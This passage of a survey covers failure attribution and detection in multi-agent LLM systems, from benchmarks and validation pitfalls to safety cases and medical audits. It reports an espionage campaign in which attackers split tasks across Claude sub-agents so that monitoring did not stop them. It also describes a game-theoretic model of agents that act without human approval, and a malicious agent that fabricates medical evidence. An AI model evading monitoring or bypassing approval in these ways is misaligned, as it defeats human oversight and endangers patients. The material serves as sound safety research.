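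*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which shortens the trace before a judge reads it. A network trained on successful runs selects the most unusual fifth of the steps, and the judge receives only these and the steps directly connected to them. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on Who&When from 16.3% to 29.9%. It also raised the accuracy of CORRECT, a method that gives the judge descriptions of known errors, from 41.9% to 50.0%. With DuoTrace, CORRECT named the right agent in 72.3% of runs.

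The remaining difficulty is mostly in choosing among the candidate steps. In the short runs, the selected fifth of the steps included the decisive one 98.4% of the time, but the best judge picked it only 58.7% of the time.

### How the methods compare

The table shows how often each method found the right step in Who&When. Researchers other than the developers tested AgenTracer, CHIEF and FAMAS.

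| Method | Model used | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading step by step | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Judge prompted directly | Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Trained tracer (AgenTracer) | Its own | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Causal graph (CHIEF) | GPT-4o | 25.9% | 14.9% |
| Attention patterns (SOAP) | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Repeated runs (FAMAS) | No LLM judge | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Hypothetical repairs (SIRCA) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.7% | 22.4% |
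| Known errors plus filter (CORRECT with DuoTrace) | Qwen3.5-plus | 58.7% | 31.0% |

These figures do not reliably rank the methods, because the studies used different models and sometimes different parts of the benchmark. The choice of model can matter more than the method. Without DuoTrace, CORRECT found the right step in 51.6% of short runs with Qwen3.5-plus, but another study measured 15.3% with GPT-4o. The results for Opus 5 suggest that simply asking a strong current model works about as well as many specialised methods running on weaker ones. None of these studies ran the specialised methods on Opus 5, so it is unclear how much they would add.

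FAMAS ranked first on the long runs and near the bottom on the short ones. It may have done better on long runs because comparing runs does not require a model to find a single sentence in a long text. The advantage is small in absolute terms, at 24 of 58 runs.

### Fuller and longer traces

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but a developer may also need to know what the agent had read, as with the missing closing time in the lecture example. TraceElephant (2026), a benchmark of 220 human-reviewed failures, includes the context each agent saw at each step. Zheng and colleagues report its main finding, that complete traces can substantially improve attribution. SOAP discarded this context and still found the right step in 42.6% of runs from one system and 30.4% from another.

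TraceElephant also uses a different target, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the trip example, that point is step 5, because until then the checker could still have noticed the wrong hotel price. Who&When's definition gives step 2, so the same answer for the same run can be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

Who&When Pro (2026) is much larger, with 12,326 failures, but its errors are synthetic, its runs average 7.5 steps and people reviewed only 100 of them. TRAIL (2025) is another benchmark for locating problems in traces.

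*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 human-labelled runs that failed without any inserted fault. They average 156 steps, and at least half continue for 48 or more steps after the decisive step. The tasks include software repair, web browsing and customer service, but 685 of the runs are travel planning.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, five existing methods identified the responsible step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When runs but only 2.8% to 13.2% of LongRCA Bench runs. LongRCA Bench has longer runs, which may explain the gap, but its tasks and types of team also differ, and accuracy did not fall steadily as runs got longer.

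RCTA, a method proposed alongside the benchmark, found the right step in 24.1% of runs and the right agent in 51.1%. Always naming the agent most often responsible in each set of tasks would have scored 40.3% on identifying the agent. RCTA summarises the trace in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves their original text. It then looks up the instruction the agent had received. If the instruction already contained the error and the agent followed it faithfully, the instruction is the decisive step.

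A stronger model helped moderately. On a sample of 200 runs, RCTA found the right step 30.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Given the whole trace without RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step 17.0% of the time.

### Is there one responsible step?

All these scores depend on the label being right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations. Suppose a team of agents starts writing code to answer a question when it could have looked up the answer on the web. An analyst who expects a web search will mark the first line of code as the mistake, while one who considers code acceptable will look for a later bug.

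In one study, three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The study therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them and tests whether a model produces a similar ranking.

These figures do not measure how often experts disagree about the decisive step, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Some disagreements may concern minor mistakes that all three would have ranked below the same main cause. *LongRCA Bench* provides a better measure, because each annotator had to name one step. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same agent in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. RCTA's 24.1% looks less poor when compared with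 the 40.3% agreement rate instead of a perfect score, although experts later resolved the disagreements to produce the labels RCTA was tested on.

In and colleagues go further and conclude that language models are good at attribution and that earlier benchmarks made them look bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 on short runs and 0.58 on long ones, where random rankings scored 0.42 and 0.24. But the measure they use, nDCG, gives partial credit for a ranking in the wrong order. If all three experts mark one step and a single expert marks another, a model that puts the second step first still scores 0.80:

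$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} + 1/\log_2 3}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}/\log_2 3} \approx 0.80.$$

A score of 0.80 is therefore not comparable to 80% accuracy. The researchers also used newer models than the original Who&When study used, new labels and a new measure, so it is hard to say which changes produced the better results.

A single target is useful for debugging because a developer has to start somewhere, and correcting the earliest decisive mistake may prevent the later ones that followed from it. Zhu and colleagues defend the choice on these grounds and appeal to Occam's razor. A single target also makes methods easy to compare, and the comparison can hold despite some disagreement about labels. When the LongRCA researchers repeatedly sampled from the different labels that people had given to 294 of the runs, RCTA came first in all 10,000 draws.

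Identifying several causes is also difficult. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 runs from telecommunications work, each of which could have more than one labelled cause. SIRCA found an average of 36.4% of the causes in each run, and only 19.6% of the steps it identified were correct.

Identifying a single responsible agent and step doesn't work for problems like the overloaded database in the first section, which had no decisive step. It would send the developer to fix something that works. For other failures, a short ranked list of possible mistakes seems most practical, with the earliest plausible one at the top. The developer can correct that step, rerun the system several times, and move down the list if it still fails.

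## How are detectors validated, and what do their scores mean?

Researchers score a detector by comparing its verdicts with labels they treat as correct, known as the ground truth. These labels can come from people who read the traces, errors the researchers inserted, an automatic check of the result, or replaying the run. Each source has its own weaknesses, and some make the correct label easy to guess without reading the run.

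### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Cost | Realism | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read the trace | High | High, if the failures arose naturally | Readers miss failures or choose different steps |
| Inserted errors | Low, once the software exists | Uncertain | The errors differ from natural ones or leave an obvious pattern |
| Automatic check of the final state | Very low | High, for tasks with a checkable result | The check does not locate the error and misses harm elsewhere |
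| Counterfactual replay | Low for a database, high if agents must run again | High, where it applies | No single step was decisive, or the replay differs from the original run |

Experts working with Zhang and colleagues took about 27 minutes to label each run in Who&When. Longer runs can also produce more disagreement between annotators. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

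An LLM judge can label far more runs than people can, but its labels are incomplete. In *MASIF* (2026), two people independently checked 45 traces that a judge had labelled. Between them, they found 21 failures that the judge had missed, but only five of these were found by both people, so human labels are probably incomplete too.

Using a judge's labels can also distort later tests of the same judge. For part of its benchmark, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted an agent's permission as unnecessary only if two models agreed that it was. Either model would therefore catch every permission labelled unnecessary, however poor its judgement, so the researchers tested a different model.

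An automatic check, such as the database comparison used by Naagarajan and Streif, avoids these disagreements but covers only what its designers chose to compare. The negotiating agents described earlier passed all ten outcome checks even though one of them had disclosed confidential information.

### Inserting errors on purpose

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced 9,533 labelled failures without human annotators. They started with tasks that a team of agents had solved under settings that made the agents' behaviour as repeatable as possible. To cause one of MAST's 14 types of failure, they then had a separate language model alter what one or more chosen agents read or replace what they wrote. In a maths task, for example, it might substitute a plausible but wrong calculation. They kept a run only if the team then failed, and labelled it with the agents and failure types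 they had targeted.

These labels are reliable only if nothing else changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an objection from Who&When Pro's developers that when software reruns the whole task, as in Aegis, the steps before the inserted error may also come out differently. The developers do not report how often this happens. Who&When Pro instead replays the original steps up to the insertion and, according to *ReCast* (2026), keeps only errors that turn a successful run into a failure.

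A detector can also locate inserted errors by their usual position in a run, without recognizing what went wrong. *AgentTrace* (2026) placed 60% of the errors in its 550 synthetic failures at step 2 or 3 of runs with 8 to 15 actions. If those errors were split evenly between the two steps, always naming step 2 would be right 30% of the time, compared with 7% to 13% for random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for inserted errors. Each error should match a documented kind of failure, and people should confirm that it is a real fault. The label should not depend on any detector. Altered runs should otherwise resemble clean ones, and no simple rule based on how the data was built should reveal the error. Neither of the researchers' own two sets of inserted errors met all five. In one set, a simple rule found every altered step because the edit broke a pattern that held in all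 the clean runs.

### Do detectors trained on inserted errors find natural failures?

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the errors they had inserted, then tested them on new inserted errors and on the natural failures in Who&When. The table shows three of these models' F1 scores for naming the faulty agents. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, here multiplied by 100.

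| Model | Inserted errors, before | Inserted errors, after | Natural failures, before | Natural failures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 60.0 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 64.8 | 27.8 | 45.5 |

All three models improved greatly on inserted errors, but two of them hardly improved on natural failures. The third, Qwen3-8B, gained almost 18 points on natural failures but still finished below Qwen2.5-14B's starting score.

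When training went past two passes through the data, scores kept rising on inserted errors but fell on Who&When. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model was learning the style of the synthetic runs. They stopped at two passes partly because of the Who&When results, so those results are slightly inflated. Reinforcement learning that rewarded partly correct answers sometimes transferred better to natural failures. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 8 points on inserted errors and 10 on natural failures.

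A later test by another group was less favourable. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on the Aegis data. Its F1 score was 86.6 on inserted errors and 31.8 on Who&When, where GPT-4o-mini scored 49.3 without fine-tuning. They also tested two methods for finding the faulty step, both trained on another dataset that includes inserted errors. Between that dataset and Who&When, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 19.0% for StepFinder and from 63.3% to 20.1% for their own method, ASCon. Who&When also has different tasks and agent systems, so these drops cannot be attributed to the use of inserted errors alone.

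Still, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro received ASCon's output as a hint along with the run, its accuracy in finding the step rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. A comparison with hints based only on a step's position would show how much of this gain came from the content of the runs.

Monitors that only decide whether a run is failing can have the same problem. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) built monitors from healthy runs and tested them mainly on inserted errors, such as loops and corrupted tool results. On a small set of natural failures, the monitors' AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to score failed runs lower than successful ones. Seven of these failures were runs that had simply stopped, and a five-line program caught all seven by checking whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool call.

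### What replay can verify

Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step of a run. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, the rule found the labelled step 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Their own method, which picks the step with the most unusual activations, found it 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. A GPT-4o judge also did worse than the rule on all three sets.

The rule did well because most of these agents had stopped too early. For such runs, the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, and this is usually the last step. When they explained this convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Some of its apparent mistakes had therefore come from using a different definition of a decisive step.

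Replay can test whether a failed run has a decisive step. The researchers rebuilt the database as it stood after each step, then applied the correct actions. If these still produced the correct final database, the agent could have succeeded from that point. If they worked after step 4 but not after step 5, step 5 was decisive. Only 11.1% of the 596 failures had such a step. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule based on position identified it 44% of the time, about the same as the 43% expected from random guessing in these short runs.

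The share of failures with a decisive step also depends on what counts as recoverable. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed a coding agent's failures, 7.6% had a point after which the reference repair no longer made the code pass its tests. When they checked only whether the repair could still be applied as a patch, the share with a point of no recovery was 52.4%.

A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence, so tools failed at different moments. Saving that position removed all the differences.

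The differences never changed the final result, but this test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so their effect on a real agent is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers replay runs without edits and report how often the replays match the originals. They found no such figure for several existing replay methods, including DoVer and Who&When Pro.

### Positional lift

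Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method improves on rules that ignore the content of a run. They call this the positional lift:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the accuracy of method $f$, and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the highest accuracy among three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. On the short, algorithm-generated runs in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published scores on the same runs range from 12.5% to 51.6%, so some methods do worse than this rule, and the best is right more than three times as often.

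The table gives the lift of several published results. "Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero. RAFFLES, the best method on the short runs, uses one model to propose which step was faulty and others to evaluate the proposal.

| Method | Short runs, accuracy | Short runs, lift | Long runs, accuracy | Long runs, lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 points | 27.6% | +15.5 points |
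| AgenTracer | 42.9% | +27.0 points | 20.7% | +8.6 points (unclear) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 points | 17.2% | +5.1 points (unclear) |
| CHIEF | – | – | 29.3% | +17.2 points |
| Best result in the original Who&When study | 25.4% | +9.5 points (unclear) | 8.6% | −3.4 points (unclear) |

According to their developers' own figures, RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT keep a clear advantage on the short runs, and RAFFLES and CHIEF keep one on the long runs. But CHIEF scored only 14.9% on the long runs in the independent test mentioned in the previous section, which would leave it an advantage of less than three points.

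A better rule is to always name the second step, which is right in 26.0% of the short runs, slightly more than the best original Who&When result. On the long runs, the best fixed step is right 13.4% of the time. Together, these two rules would find the right step in about 22% of all 184 runs, more than ASCon or StepFinder did after training on other data.

A method that uses its input can still have a low lift. Where always naming the last step is right 96% of the time, even a perfect method has a lift of only four points. Naagarajan and Streif also checked that their measure can detect real skill. Of the 30 combinations of method and dataset they tested themselves, six kept a clear advantage after correction for multiple tests. In all six, a language model was looking for the first error in a mathematical solution rather than in an agent's trace.

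Scoring a detector against a single labelled step is also questionable when a run contains several errors. In TRAIL, 81.1% of 143 traces have more than one annotated error, and the average is four. A GPT-4o judge never named the exact labelled step in TRAIL, though it came within two steps in 18% of traces.

Other tasks need similar baselines, such as always naming the agent most often at fault, a rule included in the LongRCA study by Zhang and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues used six sources to test for unnecessary permissions, and in one of them the needed permission was always listed first. A rule based only on this order therefore found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

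A detector's measured gain also depends on how the baseline uses its information. Zhao and colleagues tested whether knowing which steps depend on one another helps to detect failed coding runs. Adding this information raised AUROC by 0.147 over a baseline that modeled the risk of failure as a straight-line function of a run's size. The gain disappeared when the baseline was fitted with a curve instead.

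### When failures are rare

Naagarajan and Streif's best combined monitor used activations, tool errors and the text of the run. It caught 63.2% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, a monitor with recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$ has a precision of

$$\frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 runs at three failure rates. The highest is the rate in the researchers' test data.

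| Share of runs that fail | Failed runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 8,700 | 5,498 | 130 | 98% |
| 5% | 500 | 316 | 950 | 25% |
| 1% | 100 | 63 | 990 | 6% |

At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to review 1,053 runs to find 63 failures. If each review took ten minutes, that would be about 2.8 hours per failure found. This is still far better than picking runs at random, which would find only about 11 failures in the same number of reviews.

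A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, raises the monitor's precision at a 1% failure rate to only 10% and lowers its recall to 57.6%. Reaching 50% precision with the original recall would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

Measuring a rate that low takes many successful runs. The test data for this monitor contained only 21, so a false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to about two runs. Two false alarms in 21 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful runs with no false alarms.

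### Checks for a sound validation

A sound validation should include naturally occurring failures and compare the detector with the best rules that ignore content. It should also report how many false alarms to expect at a realistic failure rate.

The detector should then be tested on a new model and a new kind of task. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by one Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885. A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most failures when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. On AFTraj-2K, the multi-agent benchmark described earlier, one of Dubey's monitors had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

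Researchers should score early-warning monitors before the outcome is known, because a detector may work well only afterward, as the collusion detectors did after the vote. Zhao and colleagues scored monitors at four points during each run. The best average AUROC was 0.818 on coding runs and 0.645 on customer-service runs. With complete traces, the best scores were only slightly higher, at 0.850 and 0.665, so missing later steps was not the main difficulty.

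Finally, researchers should test whether acting on the alarm improves results. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% or lower. They affected an agent running on GLM-4.7 much less.

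An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of good runs that it ruins, the success rate changes by

$$pr - (1-p)d.$$

The intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that fail without it, $r$ is the share of those failures it rescues, and $d$ is the share of good runs it ruins. In a household simulation where an agent failed 89% of the time, $r$ was estimated at 12% and $d$ at 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The failure rate was above that threshold, and the intervention helped by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. If only 5% of runs fail, $d$ must be less than one nineteenth of $r$, so an intervention that rescued 40% of failures could ruin no more than about 2% of good runs and still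 help.

Dubey had more success with a check that recalculated a run's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The recalculation raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs. Dubey's repair method restarted flagged runs from their last fact-gathering step. It rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%.

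Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating $p$, $r$ and $d$ in a pilot of 50 tasks before using an intervention. That may be enough for an agent that often fails, but at a 5% failure rate, 50 tasks would include only two or three failures, too few to estimate how many the intervention can rescue.

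## Why do uncharacterised failures hold back use in safety-critical settings?

People can usually correct a bad travel plan or a faulty program before it does much damage. Where an error can injure someone, as in medicine, an approver has to decide beforehand whether staff may use the system, and a good average score is not enough to decide that.

### What safety engineering asks for

Safety engineers ask for a list of hazards, evidence that dangerous failures are rarer than an agreed limit, and a tested way to detect failures and recover from them. They also ask for a safety case, a documented argument, based on this evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

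Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an influential method for finding hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as starting with the losses that analysts want to prevent. Analysts then identify the hazards that could cause those losses, the unsafe control actions that could create the hazards, and the constraints that would prevent those actions.

Suppose one agent in a hospital retrieves test results and another recommends drug doses. The loss is a poisoned patient, and the hazard is a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. An unsafe control action would be sending the recommendation before the latest kidney result arrives. The constraint might require the ordering software to reject any recommendation without a kidney result from the same day.

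STPA suits multi-agent systems because it examines interactions as well as components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that the filters, monitors and other processes around a model can interact in ways that analysing each one separately would miss. STPA can also reveal hazards before anyone has seen them cause harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied it to language-model tools that help with hazard analysis and found hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved validation errors.

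But analysts can only examine the interactions they know about. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the message board was a channel the test designers had not planned. The table compares a known failure in the hospital system with one that nobody has identified.

| Question | Known failure: the dose is based on an old kidney test | Unidentified failure |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | Analysts list it as a hazard | It is missing from the list |
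| How often does it happen? | Testers supply old results and count the wrong doses | Tests may never trigger it, or checkers may overlook it |
| How will staff notice and recover? | Software compares the dates and blocks the order | Only general safeguards, such as a pharmacist's review, can catch it |
| Why is the remaining risk acceptable? | The measured rate is below the limit | The argument wrongly assumes that the list is complete |

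No hazard list can be proved complete, even for an aircraft. The problem is worse for general-purpose agents because nobody can list everything they might do. In an August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute write that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour "that they cannot characterise or guarantee". The report gives no figures, so it is unclear how many systems this affects.

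### Why testing each agent does not certify the system

A developer might hope to simplify approval by certifying the agents one at a time. The argument against this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A test of one agent shows how it behaves on the inputs in that test.
2. In the full system, other agents write many of its inputs, and its behaviour depends on the history of the exchange.
3. Nobody can test an agent alone on every history that the other agents might produce.
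4. Harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each acceptable.
5. A system can therefore fail even though every agent in it has passed its own tests.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues support the premises about history, noting that an agent may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction and that there are too many possible histories to explore by hand. The overloaded database from the first section shows how acceptable actions can combine to cause a failure.

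A deliberate attack can exploit the same weakness. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers used Claude to split the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which they gave to separate sub-agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop the campaign.

The argument shows that agent-level tests are insufficient, but they can still be useful, and some systems may not fail. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) goes further and hypothesises that even perfect alignment of each agent cannot prevent emergent failure when feedback, topology and collective incentives dominate. Designers can reduce the problem by restricting agents' messages to a short form with a few permitted values in each field, so that testers can cover far more of what each agent might receive. Reid and colleagues recommend such structured handoffs, although a permitted value can still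 be wrong.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigibility, a safety property, can disappear when agents interact. A corrigible agent lets people oversee it and switch it off. In the paper's model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. It counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

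An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person may stop a harmful action. It has less reason to wait if the person often makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person's decisions are. The agent is corrigible exactly when

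$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the agent waits when $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without approval when $\mu$ is above that range and shuts down when $\mu$ is below it.

Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, to show how a second agent can change this. The table gives one system's payoff for each combination of choices.

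| This system's choice | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system would pass a corrigibility test if tested alone, because waiting is best when the other system is off. If both wait, each gets 6 and has no reason to change. But a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so both acting is also a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice. A system that expects the other either to act or to wait should act if it thinks the chance of the other acting is above two thirds.

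The two countries are rivals, but the problem can arise even when everyone has the same interests. In the paper's main model, both agents and the human receive the same payoff, though the agents may have different beliefs about it. If the value of two actions taken together is the sum of their separate values, corrigibility carries over from each agent to the group. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does, so it cancels out when the first agent compares its options.

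Now suppose there is an extra benefit of 0.15 if both agents act. An agent with $\mu = 0.4$ would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other agent to act, acting is worth an average of 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without approval.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because slight departures from it can break corrigibility. Not all of them do, since an agent with $\mu = 0.2$ would still wait in the same situation, where 0.35 is below the limit. The model has only two agents, which choose once and at the same time, so it does not predict how often LLM agents would bypass approval. But it does provide a counterexample, which is enough to prove that individual corrigibility cannot guarantee group corrigibility.

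### How many clean runs are enough?

The alternative is to test the whole system. Suppose it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

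The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1%, while showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. If one failure occurs during testing, that requirement rises to about 47,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a hospital that handled 500 cases a day would have a failure every 20 days.

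That much testing can be expensive. Thirty thousand runs as long as the average Opus 5 team run in *Worse Together* would use about 1.4 trillion tokens.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they recognise only a share $r$, a clean record limits the rate of recognised failures, $rp$, to about $3/n$. The bound on the true failure rate is therefore

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{rn}.$$

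If testers miss half the failures, they need 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000. If they never recognise a type of failure, then $r$, the share of failures they recognise, is zero for that type, and clean runs put no bound on its rate. More testing helps only if someone also finds a way to recognise the failure.

#### Correlated failures

Runs may not be independent. Suppose testers run each of 1,000 patient cases 30 times and see no failures. If the system always fails on certain cases and never on the others, the repetitions add no information. The 30,000 runs then count as only 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

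Correlation also weakens a safety case that relies on several agents checking the same work. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. But if a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, all three will miss about 2% of errors, roughly 20 times as many. Such shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, examined more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

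Anderson raises a related concern about safety cases based on evidence that current models do not pursue consistent hidden goals. Something in a shared environment could still cause many agents to misbehave at once, even if none had such a goal beforehand.

#### Changed conditions

The bound applies only to the system and the mix of cases that were tested. Suppose 1% of the test patients are children, and the system fails on 1% of children but never on adults. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in the test, but would be 1 in 100 in a children's hospital.

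Changing the system can also invalidate the bound. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that rewording an agent's prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Unless the developer can show that a change is harmless, the count of clean runs should restart.

The same report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and real use. With a factor of 10, a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. This makes sense for failures that the simulation produces too rarely. It does not help with failures that the simulation cannot produce, because their simulated rate is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

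Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures using adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions, such as cutting off a tool or adding a malfunctioning agent. These tests can reveal unknown types of failure, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the testers created the conditions for them.

### What tests of medical systems have found

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report the broadest test so far of medical multi-agent systems, in which agents take on roles such as specialist doctors, discuss a case and agree on an answer. They ran six systems on questions from six medical datasets, some with images, using several language models.

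The researchers read 720 records of these discussions and identified ten types of failure. They then had an LLM judge look for those types in 14,400 new runs.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the case | An agent states facts or image details that the source does not support | 16.6% |
| | An agent neglects or misreads a required input, such as an image | 4.6% |
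| Discussion | Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| | An agent does not use the specialist knowledge its role requires | 42.7% |
| | The assigned roles do not suit the case | 22.7% |
| | Conflicts remain unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | The system gives too much weight to an agent's role | 28.8% |
| | An agent contradicts its own earlier view | 18.5% |
| | The system ignores contradictions in the reasoning | 5.5% |
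| | An incorrect majority suppresses a correct minority view | 5.1% |

These rates measure how often discussions were flawed, not how often patients were harmed. Agents repeated their initial views in almost every case, for example, so repetition would be useless as a warning sign. Suppression of a correct minority view is rarer but more worrying, because the system rejected a right answer that an agent had already found.

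Medical experts checked 200 of the judge's positive labels and 200 of its negative ones. They disagreed with 48 of the positive labels and found six missed failures among the negative ones, so some of the rates in the table may be too high.

Two experts also read 360 further records and found no failure type missing from the list. By the 3/n rule, an unlisted type would appear in fewer than about 0.8% of such cases, provided the experts would have recognised it. Such measurements of how complete a failure list is are rare. But 0.8% is about 80 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the result applies only to the same systems and datasets.

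#### The best parts and a worse system

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) give an example of good components forming a poor system. They used real hospital records from 2,400 emergency patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis, and divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the condition.

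Researchers used about half of the cases to select the best of eight language models for each of three jobs. They then combined the three chosen models into a team and tested it on 1,190 other patients. The team diagnosed 67.7% of them correctly, compared with 77.4% for one of the best other teams, a difference of about 115 patients. The combined team was more accurate than only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems, although it did better than most of them at ordering tests and interpreting results.

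Bedi and colleagues attribute the result to problems with information flow and compatibility between agents, but a poor measure of component quality may explain part of it. They chose the test-ordering agent by how well it covered the recommended types of test with as few individual tests as possible, and this score did not correlate significantly with diagnostic accuracy across the systems. The agent may have ordered too few useful tests. Either way, the component scores did not predict how well the system would diagnose patients.

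#### One malicious agent

In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate attacks. With help from language models and doctors, they wrote 5,000 harmful medical requests and gave these to teams of five GPT-4o agents. In each attack, they replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations, fabricated evidence and falsely claimed professional agreement. A language model then scored the safety of the team's answers from 0 to 90. The table shows the scores for the first 100 tokens of each answer.

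| Topology | Normal team | One malicious agent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 81.8 | 79.7 | 2.6% |
| Layers of agents | 78.3 | 75.8 | 3.2% |
| Central leader | 76.2 | 71.6 | 6.0% |
| Shared pool of messages | 75.8 | 69.2 | 8.7% |

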